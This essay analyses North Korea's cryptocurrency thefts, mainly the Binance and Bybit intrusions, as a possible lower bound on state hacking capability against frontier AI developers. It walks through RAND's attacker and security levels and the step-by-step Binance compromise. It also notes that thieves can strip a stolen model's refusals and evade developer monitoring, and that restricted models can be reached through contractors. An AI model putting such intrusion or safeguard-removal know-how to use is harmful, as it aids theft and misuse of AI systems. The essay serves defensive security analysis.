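# North Korea as a Lower Bound on State Hacking Capability Against AI Developers

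## North Korea's hacking units, AI developers and what a lower bound means

North Korea runs a state hacking program that steals money, mostly cryptocurrency, on a scale no other government matches. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) reports that blockchain investigators have tied a North Korean group to the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. One argument about AI security is that if so poor and isolated a country could rob Binance, frontier AI developers (companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) should assume that China and Russia are at least as skilled. On this view, North Korea's record sets a lower bound, meaning a minimum estimate of what stronger states could do.

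### The Reconnaissance General Bureau and its hackers

Most of North Korea's hackers work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), the country's main foreign intelligence agency. *The Reconnaissance General Bureau* (Collins, 2026) dates it to 2009, when the government merged the army's reconnaissance bureau with two ruling-party offices that ran infiltration and overseas intelligence. The RGB is formally part of the army but reports directly to the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. In September 2025 a senior North Korean official referred to a "General Reconnaissance Information Bureau", which South Korea's unification ministry presumed was an enlarged RGB under a new name (The Korea Times, *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability*, 2025). The news outlet Daily NK describes the new body as a single agency for satellite, cyber, signals and human intelligence.

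A detailed description of the hacking units appears in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The team represents eleven governments, among them the United States, South Korea and Japan. It counts at least seven distinct hacking groups in the RGB's 3rd Bureau, most of them in these offices:

- The 110 Research Institute probably has the most hackers. Its four groups together make up what the team calls the Lazarus Group, and much of their work is raising money. One of them is TraderTraitor, the group that investigators blame for the Binance theft. It grew out of a team that the RGB formed in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency.
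- The 63 Research Center houses Kimsuky, which spies by sending deceptive emails to officials, journalists and foreign policy researchers, mostly South Korean and American. A sister group, Konni, has spied mainly on Russian officials since at least 2012.
- Office 970 is home to Andariel, which takes military and nuclear technology from defense, aerospace and engineering organizations. It has also attacked American hospitals with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

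Journalists and security companies often use "Lazarus" for almost any North Korean hacker, and organization charts differ. Collins, citing a 2020 US Army manual, puts Lazarus, Andariel and a theft unit called Bluenoroff under a "121st Bureau". The monitoring team now treats Bluenoroff as two groups, TraderTraitor and CryptoCore.

North Korea also sends information technology workers abroad, who take remote programming jobs with foreign companies under invented identities and pass their earnings to the state. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found delegations in at least eight countries, with 1,000 to 1,500 workers in China alone. Many report to the defense ministry or weapons-making bodies rather than the RGB, but some also carry out intrusions, and they increasingly share methods with the hackers. A company that hires one gives a potential intruder access to its systems. The head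 of Pindrop, a security company, told Sabin that North Koreans accounted for 1 in 47 job applications across its customers in 2026, up from 1 in 343 a year earlier.

The number of people involved is uncertain, and most estimates come from Seoul. Collins gathers several, and two more appear in Arthur's *North Korea doubles cyber effort* (2015) and The Korea Times' *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates attacks on S. Korea* (2024).

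| Estimate | Who made it | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5,900 "cyber warriors" | South Korean government | 2014 or earlier | Collins |
| 6,000 cyber personnel, up from 3,000 in 2013 | South Korea's defense white paper | January 2015 | Arthur |
| 1,700 hackers and about 4,200 support staff | National Security Strategy Institute | 2016 | Collins |
| 12,000 personnel, or 30,000 with research centers | CIA, at second hand | Undated | Collins |
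| Some 8,400 hackers | South Korea's Cyber Operations Command | October 2024 | The Korea Times |
| About 6,000 in the 121st Bureau alone, up from 1,000 in 2010 | No estimator named | 2026 | Collins |

The estimates differ less than they appear to. The 1,700 hackers and 4,200 support staff add up to 5,900, so the 2016 estimate may well be the earlier South Korean count broken into parts. The two largest numbers include support and research staff. Without those two numbers, the official South Korean figures rise from 3,000 in 2013 to about 8,400 in 2024. Even that trend is uncertain, because the 2015 white paper gave no details behind its total and the later count may not cover the same jobs. The monitoring team gives no total but judges that more people now work on North Korea's cyber mission than ever before.

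### A small economy under sanctions

North Korea publishes no official economic statistics, so South Korea's central bank estimates them from intelligence and trade data (Hürriyet Daily News, *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025*). The bank put North Korea's 2025 national income at 48.5 trillion won, or $33.79 billion (The Korea Times, *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025*, 2026). That is 1.8% of South Korea's national income. Income per head was 1.87 million won, roughly $1,300, or 3.6% of the South Korean level. The Binance theft alone, before any recovery of funds, was worth nearly a fifth of North Korea's annual national income.

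The isolation is partly legal. UN Security Council resolutions freeze the assets of the RGB, ban joint ventures with North Korean entities and forbid other countries to give North Koreans work permits. They also gave governments until the end of 2019 to send home any North Koreans earning money on their territory. Arms sales to the country are illegal, and its weapons agencies use front companies to buy supplies. One of them, under the munitions department, has shopped in China for drone parts. At home, the state's Korea Computer Center develops a national intranet, Kwangmyong, and separate networks for the army and the security services.

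North Korea's isolation is incomplete, mainly because of its ties to China and Russia. Collins places hacking units in Shenyang, Dalian, Guangzhou and Beijing, using trading companies as cover. The monitoring team found that North Korea had laundered money through at least fifteen Chinese banks. Trade with China and cooperation with Russia have also helped lift the economy above its 2017 level. So North Korea's hackers have few national resources behind them, but they also draw on resources from abroad.

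### Why a state would want model weights

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model's output becomes useful. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, focuses on weights because they are the product of everything expensive in AI development, namely computing power, data and improvements in method. It quotes reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running an existing model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Someone who stole the weights would still need suitable chips and a description of the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, though it might be possible to infer the architecture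 from the weights.

One motive for stealing a model is to save money. Another is to escape the developer's controls, as the RAND researcher Sella Nevo explains to Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A developer can monitor what its customers ask for, but not what happens on a copy running on someone else's machines. A thief can also remove the model's trained-in refusals with some further training. Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights would lose their value once the next generation of models arrived. Nevo thought this mattered for economic competition between countries, though a theft might still gain the thief years. It matters much less if the thief wants to do harm, because a dangerous model remains dangerous after its developer builds a better one.

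Stealing weights means exfiltrating them, or copying them out of a network without permission, while the owner keeps the original. A developer can't keep the file offline because customers need to use the model over the internet. The file's size gives some protection. Frontier weights take up terabytes, and copying out one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second but more than nine days at ten megabits per second. Restricting outgoing traffic therefore gives a developer more time to notice the theft. Research methods lack this protection. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a valuable technique can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

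### Capability and likelihood

The true value of something is at least as high as its lower bound, but could be much higher. The argument from North Korea can set a lower bound on two different things, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose a twelve-year-old climbs over a garden wall. A fit adult could presumably climb it too. The child's climb sets a lower bound on adult capability, assuming only that adults climb at least as well as children. (The inference fails if the child instead came through a gap too narrow for an adult.) But adults will not necessarily climb the wall as often as children do. An adult may want nothing in the garden, have a key to the gate, or have more to fear from the police.

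Treating North Korea as a lower bound on state capability means claiming that China and Russia could do at least what it has done if they tried. The claim that they will succeed at least as often, a lower bound on likelihood, is stronger because it also depends on whether and how they try.

A less skilled attacker can be more likely to succeed at least once if it tries more often. Call one sustained effort against one target a campaign, let *p* be the chance that a campaign succeeds, and let *n* be the number of campaigns. If the campaigns are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attacker that runs twenty campaigns, each with a 5% chance of success, has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A far more skilled attacker that runs only one campaign, with a 20% chance of success, is less likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, but the effect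 is real, and RAND gives the same caution about its own feasibility scores, which describe a single operation, because many attempts make a success somewhere more likely. Evidence that China has better hackers than North Korea is relevant to *p* but is little help in estimating *n*.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

RAND's 2024 report also defines the terms usually used to compare attackers with defenses. It sorts hacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions in full. The resources listed for each class are upper limits for one operation, and the security measures listed for each level are a small selection.

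| Class | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers | Measures at the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: multifactor login, access logs |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3: tightly controlled interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat program |
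| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: weight storage on a completely isolated network |

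Each class includes the abilities of all those below it. Of the 38 attack methods that RAND lists, eight are probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND based the scale on interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

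RAND does not put North Korea in a class. The definitions contain no country names, and the main chapters mention North Korea only for its alleged cyber budget of $400 million to $800 million, a figure that goes back to a 2015 BBC report. The classes describe operations, not countries, so one state can appear in several. OC4 seems a reasonable guess for North Korea's larger efforts, since a force of several thousand could spare a hundred people for a year. OC5 is less plausible because it involves a thousand people, about an eighth of the 2024 South Korean estimate of the force, and $1 billion, which is more than the whole alleged budget.

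However, a successful theft does not show which class of operation carried it out. Some of North Korea's thefts may have required only an OC3 operation, meaning ten good hackers with a few months and $1 million. Any such thefts are evidence of weak defenses as much as of strong attackers.

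## What North Korea has stolen and how well its victims were defended

North Korea's thefts are good evidence of skill only if the victims were hard to rob. Investigators can measure the sums fairly well, because cryptocurrency payments leave a public trail. The defenses are harder to judge, since most of what outsiders know about them comes from the victims, who have an interest in describing their attackers as formidable.

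### From a central bank to cryptocurrency exchanges

Sabin writes that North Korean hackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and took $81 million. Since then they have concentrated on cryptocurrency, which is recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Its owner spends it by signing a payment with a private key, a secret number held in a "wallet", and no bank can reverse the payment. Thieves can therefore move stolen coins across borders within minutes, though investigators can use the ledger to trace the coins.

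North Korea targets cryptocurrency firms partly because stolen cryptocurrency is easy to launder. Fischer (2026) argues in *Learning the Hard Way*, an essay for the advocacy group Better Markets, that this makes the firms especially vulnerable, even setting aside whether their defenses match those of large banks. If so, North Korea's preference for exchanges is only weak evidence that exchanges are easier to break into than banks.

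The table below lists the main thefts and one smaller one. Several of its sums come from the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, a technical study of three of the thefts (DPRK is short for North Korea's official name). Others come from Trend Micro's *TraderTraitor(トレイダートレイター)とは?* (2024), Donnelly's *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026), and SEAL (2025), a group of security volunteers that helps the FBI warn likely victims. Drift and KelpDAO are decentralized finance projects, which offer financial services through software on a blockchain.

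| Date | Victim | Sum stolen | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Bangladesh's central bank | $81 million | Sabin |
| 2022 | Ronin, a "bridge" for moving coins between blockchains | $625 million | *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* |
| May 2024 | DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange | $308 million | Trend Micro |
| Early 2025 | Phemex, an exchange | Over $70 million | SEAL |
| February 2025 | Bybit, an exchange | $1.5 billion | SEAL |
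| April 2026 | Drift | $285 million | *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* |
| April 2026 | KelpDAO | $291 million | *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* |
| September 2026 | Bitget, an exchange | $387 million | Donnelly |
| October 29, 2026 | Binance, the largest exchange | About $6.3 billion | Sabin |

The FBI has publicly blamed TraderTraitor for at least three of these thefts, from DMM Bitcoin, Bybit and Binance. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, named TraderTraitor "with high confidence" on the day of the Binance theft, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026), and pointed to several features that matched earlier North Korean thefts. A day later, *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) by Chainalysis, another tracing company, reached the same conclusion from the movement of the money in the first hours. The FBI and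 other American agencies also blamed TraderTraitor over the weekend, and North Korea denied any role.

### Totals since 2017

TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published the day after the Binance theft, gives the most recent total. It covers 100 thefts since 2017, and North Korea stole $7.4 billion of the $12.8 billion in 2026.

Five thefts, from Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin, make up $9.1 billion, most of the money stolen. The other 95 average about $39 million each. The Binance theft took almost as much as all the earlier ones combined. One very large theft can also distort North Korea's share of all the cryptocurrency that hackers steal, which TRM puts at 85% for 2026 so far, up from 7% in 2020. The 85% implies that everyone else stole about $1.3 billion in 2026. North Korea took just over $1 billion apart from Binance, so without that theft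 its share would be about 44%. Eric Jardine, the head of research at Chainalysis, told Sabin that North Korea takes the bulk of the stolen value "in any given year". That matches TRM's figure for 2026 but not its figure for 2020.

Other counts give different totals, partly because cryptocurrency prices move. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) reports that TRM valued the stolen coins at $6.36 billion when they left Binance, but at $6.23 billion at the prices when it reported. Chainalysis put the sum at about $6.4 billion, and Binance put it at $6.34 billion. Such small differences can add up over a hundred thefts.

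Estimates differ more when analysts disagree about which thefts North Korea committed. Investigators have to infer responsibility from methods and laundering patterns, and some cases are doubtful. The Associated Press reports that in December 2022 South Korea's spy agency estimated that North Korea had stolen 1.5 trillion won ($1.1 billion) in virtual assets over five years. The Ronin theft alone would make up more than half of that. Within hours of the Bybit theft, SEAL estimated that North Korea had stolen about $1.5 billion in all of 2024, roughly the amount Bybit had just lost.

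The totals also count money taken from victims' wallets whether or not North Korea could spend it. TRM's $12.8 billion includes nearly $2.7 billion of Binance's money that other companies and organizations froze soon after the theft.

### How the Binance theft worked

Customers expect to withdraw their money quickly, so an exchange keeps part of its funds in "hot wallets", which are connected to the internet and pay out without a person approving each payment. One of the Binance wallets involved has handled more than 31 million transactions, according to Donnelly. A thief can empty such a wallet by stealing its private key or by getting the exchange's own system to sign the thief's payments. The second happened at Binance, whose first statement, *Security Incident Update*, reported no evidence that any key had leaked.

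*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) and *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026) both describe a fuller account that Binance published on November 3. The account begins in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallet infrastructure was looking for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. Binance's security staff noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues on the team.

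In September they approached a different employee, a software engineer whose profile on a genuine job site mentioned Binance. Someone posing as a project director arranged two interviews, one with a supposed human resources representative and one with the supposed chief executive of a nonexistent company. The engineer then had to download some code as a test, and did so on a Binance-issued computer. Malware in the code replaced a common programming tool with a malicious copy. Binance's security software did not detect the malware, and the attackers removed traces of how they had got in.

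On October 20 the attackers used this computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the computers of two more engineers, including the infrastructure engineer from June. On that engineer's computer they soon found a token, a kind of digital pass, that let its holder deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.

On October 29 the attackers logged in to the third engineer's computer with the infrastructure engineer's credentials, deployed a container and ran a script inside it. This gave them access to the signing service, the system that authorizes payments from Binance's wallets. On the Ethereum blockchain they exploited a feature that lets an account hand some of its powers to a program without revealing its private key. They used the signing service to authorize their own program to act for a Binance hot wallet, then used the program to empty the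 wallet. Chainalysis found that on other blockchains the money seems to have left through ordinary signed payments.

The first transactions, at about 4:20 p.m. Eastern Time, moved almost $400 million and set off an alert at Binance. While staff were investigating, another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left. About fifty more transactions brought the total to $6.34 billion. TRM found that most of the money had gone within about 20 minutes.

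The attackers then had to move the money before companies could freeze it. Bitcoin and ether, Ethereum's own currency, have no issuer that can freeze them. But billions of dollars of the haul were in stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep each one worth a dollar and can block any wallet from moving them. The attackers sent $500 million of stablecoins to one wallet and began swapping them for ether. In nearly 20 minutes they turned $325 million into $285 million, a 12% loss they probably accepted because they were short of time. The first freezes came at 5:14 p.m., less than an hour after the first transfer. Binance eventually counted about $2.85 billion as frozen, or 45% of the haul. Over the next few days, according to the tracing company Elliptic, the attackers spread the rest across about 12,000 wallets in some 40,000 transactions. Jardine told Sabin that parts of the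 operation moved too fast for a person to have approved each step.

TRM found that the hackers began preparing only 36 hours before the theft, while Binance described a campaign that began in June. TRM's 36 hours probably cover the last preparations visible on the blockchains, while Binance's five months cover the intrusion. TRM specializes in following transactions on blockchains, which would show an attacker setting up wallets for a theft but not a fake job interview or an infected computer inside Binance. It also published its finding on October 29, five days before Binance's account appeared. The dates are consistent with this explanation, since 36 hours before the first transfer was early on October 28, eight days after the attackers had spread to the infrastructure engineer's computer.

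The time the theft took matters for judging the attackers' resources. They worked patiently for five months, which doesn't imply that they were extraordinarily good or that Binance was extraordinarily careless. Robbing the world's largest exchange from scratch in 36 hours would have implied one or the other.

### How good Binance's defenses were

Binance was well funded. It promised to cover the whole loss from an emergency fund and its own money, and it began to restore withdrawals on November 1. Its security team also knew about North Korean hackers and was looking for them before the successful attack. Greig reports that the company stopped 57 North Korean attempts against its staff and systems during 2026, including fake job offers, malware disguised as developer tools, altered browser extensions and malicious video-conferencing software.

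Shah (2026) takes a harsher view in *The Largest Crypto Heist in History Could Have Been Avoided*, an analysis published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and asks what it will take for policymakers to wake up to such threats. In *Analysis-Binance hack reveals crypto’s uphill battle against hackers*, Vicens and Lang (2026) of Reuters report that security experts questioned whether exchanges have adequate internal controls to limit what an intruder can do after compromising one employee.

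Much in Binance's own account supports these critics. The clearest example is the infrastructure engineer's computer. Binance had known since June that attackers had reached this engineer, and had replaced the computer. In October attackers compromised the engineer's computer again, and this time it held a token that helped them reach the signing service. Binance couldn't stop every employee from running a malicious download, but it could have limited what an intruder gained from one by keeping such tokens off engineers' computers or requiring a second person to approve each deployment.

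Binance was also slow to stop the theft. An outflow of almost $400 million raised an alert but did not stop the payments, and more than ten times that amount followed. The company admitted that it lost valuable time because staff had to work out, during the theft, how to revoke the attackers' access and authorizations. A rehearsed procedure might have saved a large part of the money. Binance later announced tighter controls on devices and stronger risk controls on its wallet services, which suggests it thought these had been weak.

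Binance had some warning too. Fake recruiters and infected developer tools were familiar North Korean methods by 2026. SEAL had publicly warned about TraderTraitor's "specific and recognizable" techniques in February 2025. Five weeks before the Binance theft, Bitget lost $387 million in the same way, according to Donnelly.

In Binance's defense, the weak points are easy to see after an attacker has used them, and its staff had to guard many others at the same time. Automatic signing is also hard for an exchange to give up, because people can't check each of the millions of payments a wallet makes, although the exchange could hold back unusually large ones. Calling the theft avoidable doesn't mean Binance was poorly defended, since a different decision somewhere would have prevented almost any theft.

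Binance seems to have been good at keeping intruders out and much worse at containing one who got in. Assessing these separately is more useful for the argument about AI developers than giving a single grade, because an attacker has to overcome both defenses. North Korea has shown that it can eventually get malware onto an engineer's computer at a rich company that expects the attempt. There is less evidence that it could get from that computer to the company's most valuable asset through strong internal barriers.

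Little in Binance's account clearly requires more than what RAND classes as an OC3 operation, carried out by ten professionals. Binance calls the September malware "0-day", apparently because no security tool recognized it yet. But the malware didn't need an unknown flaw in Binance's software to get in, because an employee ran it. The Ethereum step took specialist knowledge and the laundering took good automation, but a small team could have both. The published accounts give no headcount, and North Korea may well have used far more people, but the theft alone doesn't prove that it can mount an OC4 operation.

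Two weaknesses in the evidence limit confidence in either view. Binance wrote the only detailed account of what happened inside its network, and most companies call an attack "sophisticated" after a breach. Binance has hired an outside security company to check its findings. The account has also changed once already. The first statement, within hours of the theft, pointed to a single engineer's laptop, but the November report described three compromised engineers and a campaign that began in June.

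### Bybit and the other victims

Bybit also had the money to defend itself. It was one of the largest exchanges in the world when it lost about 400,000 ether on February 21, 2025. Its approval process appeared strong. Bybit used Safe{Wallet}, a platform that requires several people to approve a transaction before the money moves, and the approvers had hardware wallets, small separate devices that hold the private keys.

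The attackers got around these protections by attacking the supplier, Safe{Wallet}. Elastic, a security company, re-created the theft in *Bit ByBit* to test ways of detecting it. Its re-creation starts with the compromise of a Safe{Wallet} developer's Mac. From there the attackers used stolen session tokens, which keep a user logged in, to get into Safe{Wallet}'s cloud systems and change the code of its website. When Bybit's staff approved what they thought was a routine transaction, the altered code sent Bybit's ether to the attackers.

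*Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Bybit's signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the hardware device. That check would not have depended on the supplier's website. Requiring several signatures protects against one dishonest or careless signer, but it does little when all the signers trust the same tampered page. Bybit and Binance both kept their private keys and then authorized the thefts with them. Binance's own engineers let the attackers in, whereas Bybit's attackers came through a developer at another company, whose computer Bybit did not control.

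The remaining victims are weaker evidence. Bangladesh's central bank had large reserves but may still have spent little on computer security. DMM Bitcoin announced that it would close after losing $308 million, a sum that Binance or Bybit could have absorbed. Ronin, Drift and KelpDAO were not exchanges on Binance's scale either. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* describes a shift from "basic hot wallet compromises" to attacks on the suppliers of large institutions, and Ronin is the earliest of its three cases.

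Small victims were not necessarily careless, though. Greig describes the Drift theft as a sophisticated operation that involved fake companies and people playing roles, which suggests that Drift was not an easy target. The 95 thefts outside TRM's top five had an average loss of $39 million, but one can infer almost nothing about the victims' security from that figure.

The claim that North Korea beats well-funded defenders therefore rests mainly on Binance and Bybit. They account for about 61% of the money in TRM's total but only two of its 100 thefts. Two thefts are enough to show that North Korea can rob such companies, but far too few to estimate how often it would succeed against others like them.

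### Attempts that failed

TRM's list of 100 thefts includes only successes, so it makes North Korea's hackers look better than they are. Most failures stay private because an exchange that keeps an intruder out, unlike one that loses a billion dollars, has no missing money to explain to customers and the police.

Some failures do become public. In Bangladesh the hackers got in but took less than a tenth of the money they wanted. At Binance they lost control of nearly half of what they had moved. In its warning after the Bybit theft, SEAL said it had been helping the FBI notify possible victims of TraderTraitor before an attack succeeded. Some of those notifications may have prevented thefts, though SEAL gives no number.

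Binance's count of 57 stopped attempts is the best available, and it gives a rough idea of how North Korea succeeds. Suppose the September approach was the only one to get through in 2026, so that one attempt in 58 (about 1.7%) worked. If each attempt independently had that chance, 58 attempts would produce at least one success about 64% of the time. Binance faced an attempt about every five days, and at that rate a company that stopped more than 98% of attempts could still expect at least one to succeed within a year.

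In the earlier formula's terms, *p* is small and *n* is large here, except that the tries are approaches within what may have been a single campaign against Binance. Such persistence is a real capability. It requires a large staff, patience and a government that does not mind its hackers getting caught, but less technical brilliance than the size of the theft suggests.

The 1.7% is only illustrative, because one success is too few to establish a rate and the attempts against Binance varied. Some were probably crude, and others may have come close to succeeding. The attempts were not independent either. The attackers failed in June but learned the names of people worth attacking, and in October they returned to the same engineer. The count also leaves out any attempt that Binance did not notice, and the September malware was on a company computer for at least four weeks before the money moved.

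## The argument from North Korea to China and Russia

The Binance and Bybit thefts show that North Korea can rob rich companies that expect an attack. Neither theft involved China, Russia or an AI developer, so a conclusion about them needs further premises. In its strongest form the argument has four:

1. North Korea has repeatedly beaten well-funded defenders.
2. Frontier AI developers are no better protected than those defenders against the methods North Korea used.
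3. China and Russia have every relevant skill to at least the same degree as North Korea.
4. China and Russia would try at least as hard to rob AI developers as North Korea has tried to rob exchanges, and under no tighter constraints.

If all four are true, China and Russia are at least as likely to rob a frontier AI developer as North Korea was to rob a rich exchange.

The word "repeatedly" in premise 1 rules out a single lucky success, though only Binance and Bybit clearly count as well-funded. Premise 2 is about particular methods, such as fake recruiters and infected developer tools, but it has to cover the whole route from an engineer's laptop to the weights. Binance was much better at keeping intruders out than at containing one who got in. Premise 2 is false if an AI developer's engineers are just as easy to fool but its internal barriers are stronger.

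### From capability to likelihood

The first three premises are all about *p*, the chance that one campaign succeeds. Taking China as the example, they form a chain:

*p*(China against a developer) ≥ *p*(North Korea against a developer) ≥ *p*(North Korea against an exchange)

Premise 3 gives the left-hand inequality if both countries put the same effort into a campaign. Premise 2 gives the right-hand inequality, and premise 1 implies that the last term is well above zero. The result is a lower bound on capability, so it holds even if China never attempts a campaign.

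Likelihood also depends on *n*, the number of campaigns, and is zero when *n* is zero, however good the hackers are. Under premise 4, China's *n* is at least as large as North Korea's. The premise's clause about constraints is also necessary, because a government that forbids its hackers to use certain methods lowers its *p*. Adding premise 4 therefore turns the bound on capability into a bound on likelihood.

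Premise 4 is stronger than the argument needs, because greater skill can make up for fewer attempts. Fifty-eight attempts with a 1.7% chance each, the illustrative figures for Binance, give about a 64% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts with a 10% chance each give 65%. When the chances are small, an attacker whose *p* is six times higher can try about a sixth as often and do roughly as well. So the bound on likelihood fails only if China or Russia makes so many fewer attempts than North Korea that its higher *p* doesn't make up for the difference.

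There are two main rival views. One is that North Korea's record sets a lower bound on what China and Russia could do, but not on how often they will succeed, because premise 4 is unproven or false. The other is that North Korea's record sets no bound on other states, because North Korea is a special case in having built its hacking around theft.

### Why total size is not enough

China's cyber forces could be many times larger than North Korea's and premise 3 could still be false, because a theft like the one at Binance requires success at every stage. The attackers had to fool an engineer, write malware that the security software missed, spread to other computers, understand an unfamiliar payment system well enough to misuse it, and move the money before anyone froze it. If the stages are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so a low chance at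 any one stage makes the whole campaign unlikely to succeed.

Suppose that North Korea has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of five stages of a campaign, or about a 3.1% chance overall. A larger rival has an 80% chance at four of the stages but only a 5% chance at the fifth. Its overall chance is about 2.0%, lower than North Korea's even though it is much better at four of the five stages. More staff would let the rival run more campaigns, but extra malware authors would be little help at a stage that requires someone to pose convincingly as a recruiter.

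Being at least as good at every stage is enough for premise 3 but not necessary. If the rival had a 10% chance at its weak stage instead of 5%, its overall chance would be 4.1%, which is higher than North Korea's even though the rival would still be worse at that stage. But nobody has reliable figures for real hacking units, so nobody can calculate whether a rival's strengths outweigh a weakness. The safest way to support the premise is to compare the skills one at a time and find none at which the rival is worse.

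Only some of North Korea's skills are relevant, though. A thief who copies model weights has no stolen coins to launder, so it doesn't matter whether North Korea launders money better than other states. A state may also avoid a stage it is bad at, for example by bribing an employee if its fake recruiters are unconvincing. But stealing weights may require something that North Korea's thefts did not, such as getting terabytes of data out of a network unnoticed. North Korea's record is no evidence of how well any country would do that.

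### Who makes the argument

No widely read text seems to set out all four premises together. Several authors have argued for parts of the case, usually without mentioning the cryptocurrency thefts.

The closest is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that AI developers were not on track to secure their weights against "rogue actors like North Korea, let alone an all-out effort by China". "Let alone" implies something like premise 3, that any defense that fails against North Korea is certain to fail against China. The series also describes Google DeepMind's published security levels and places the protection needed against "the North Koreas of the world" one level below that needed against the top priorities of the most capable states.

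Aschenbrenner assumes this ranking rather than deriving it from North Korea's thefts. He also warns that poor security means building advanced AI for the Chinese Communist Party and "even North Korea", but "even" here refers to who might end up with the technology, not to a claim that North Korea's skills set a minimum for other countries.

On premise 4, Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would become the top priority of every intelligence agency within a few years, but he judged that in 2024 the Chinese leadership probably did not yet appreciate the stakes and was not making its most extreme efforts. He also cited an unnamed security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights of a very advanced model, even after a crash program by the developer, if the theft were China's first priority. The estimate assumes this priority, so it is a claim about capability.

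Ladish (2024), in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, relied on a more general ranking of states. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, said that the best state hackers are extremely good and can compromise almost any target, while the worst are "okay". He guessed that most AI developers were then between SL2 and SL3, which would leave them open to even moderately resourced state attacks, and thought it realistic that the top states would make these developers a high priority. These claims cover premise 2 and much of premise 4.

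The same talk gives a reason to doubt premise 4. Advanced attacks often use zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. Finding new ones can cost millions of dollars, and each use risks revealing the flaw to the maker, who can then fix it. Ladish concluded that advanced states must choose their targets carefully. North Korea's fake job interviews are cheap by comparison, and a failed one reveals little. The most skilled attackers may therefore have a reason to make fewer attempts, at least with their best tools.

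Ladish also drew a lesson from Lapsus$, a loose hacking group much weaker than North Korea. He described it, with some exaggeration, as a group of teenagers. In 2022 it stole source code and 71,000 employees' login details from the chipmaker Nvidia, and it also hacked Microsoft. It got in by tricking people and needed no zero-days. A lower bound based on Lapsus$ is harder to dispute than one based on North Korea, because hardly anyone would argue that Chinese intelligence is less capable than Lapsus$. But it is also lower, because North Korea's record adds evidence of a five-month operation that reached one of the victim's most closely guarded systems.

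The interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* gives separate evidence for premises 2 and 3. Nevo calls machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" and worse than other software. As evidence of what Russia and China can do, the interview describes Russia's SolarWinds hack, which reached more than 200 chosen organizations through one software supplier, and Chinese rules that require researchers to report newly found flaws to the government.

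The main reason to argue from North Korea, even with direct evidence about Russia and China, is that its successes are easier to see. Spies try to leave no sign that they took anything, and the SolarWinds hackers had about 14 months of access before anyone caught them. Ladish says that most state attacks are never detected. He infers this from leaked US National Security Agency records, since most of the targets in them do not appear in public reports of breaches. When an exchange loses billions of dollars, both the exchange and the public notice within hours. The record of North Korea's thefts is therefore a more complete list of one country's successes than anything available for China or Russia.

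Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, published in April 2026, gives some support to the view that North Korea is a special case. The security company was responding to reports that outsiders had gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model with help from a contractor's employee. It argues that hackers can reach restricted AI models by misusing a contractor's access, getting hired under a false identity or compromising a supplier. North Korea already places fake workers in foreign companies, and it robbed Bybit through a supplier. So far this evidence supports premise 2.

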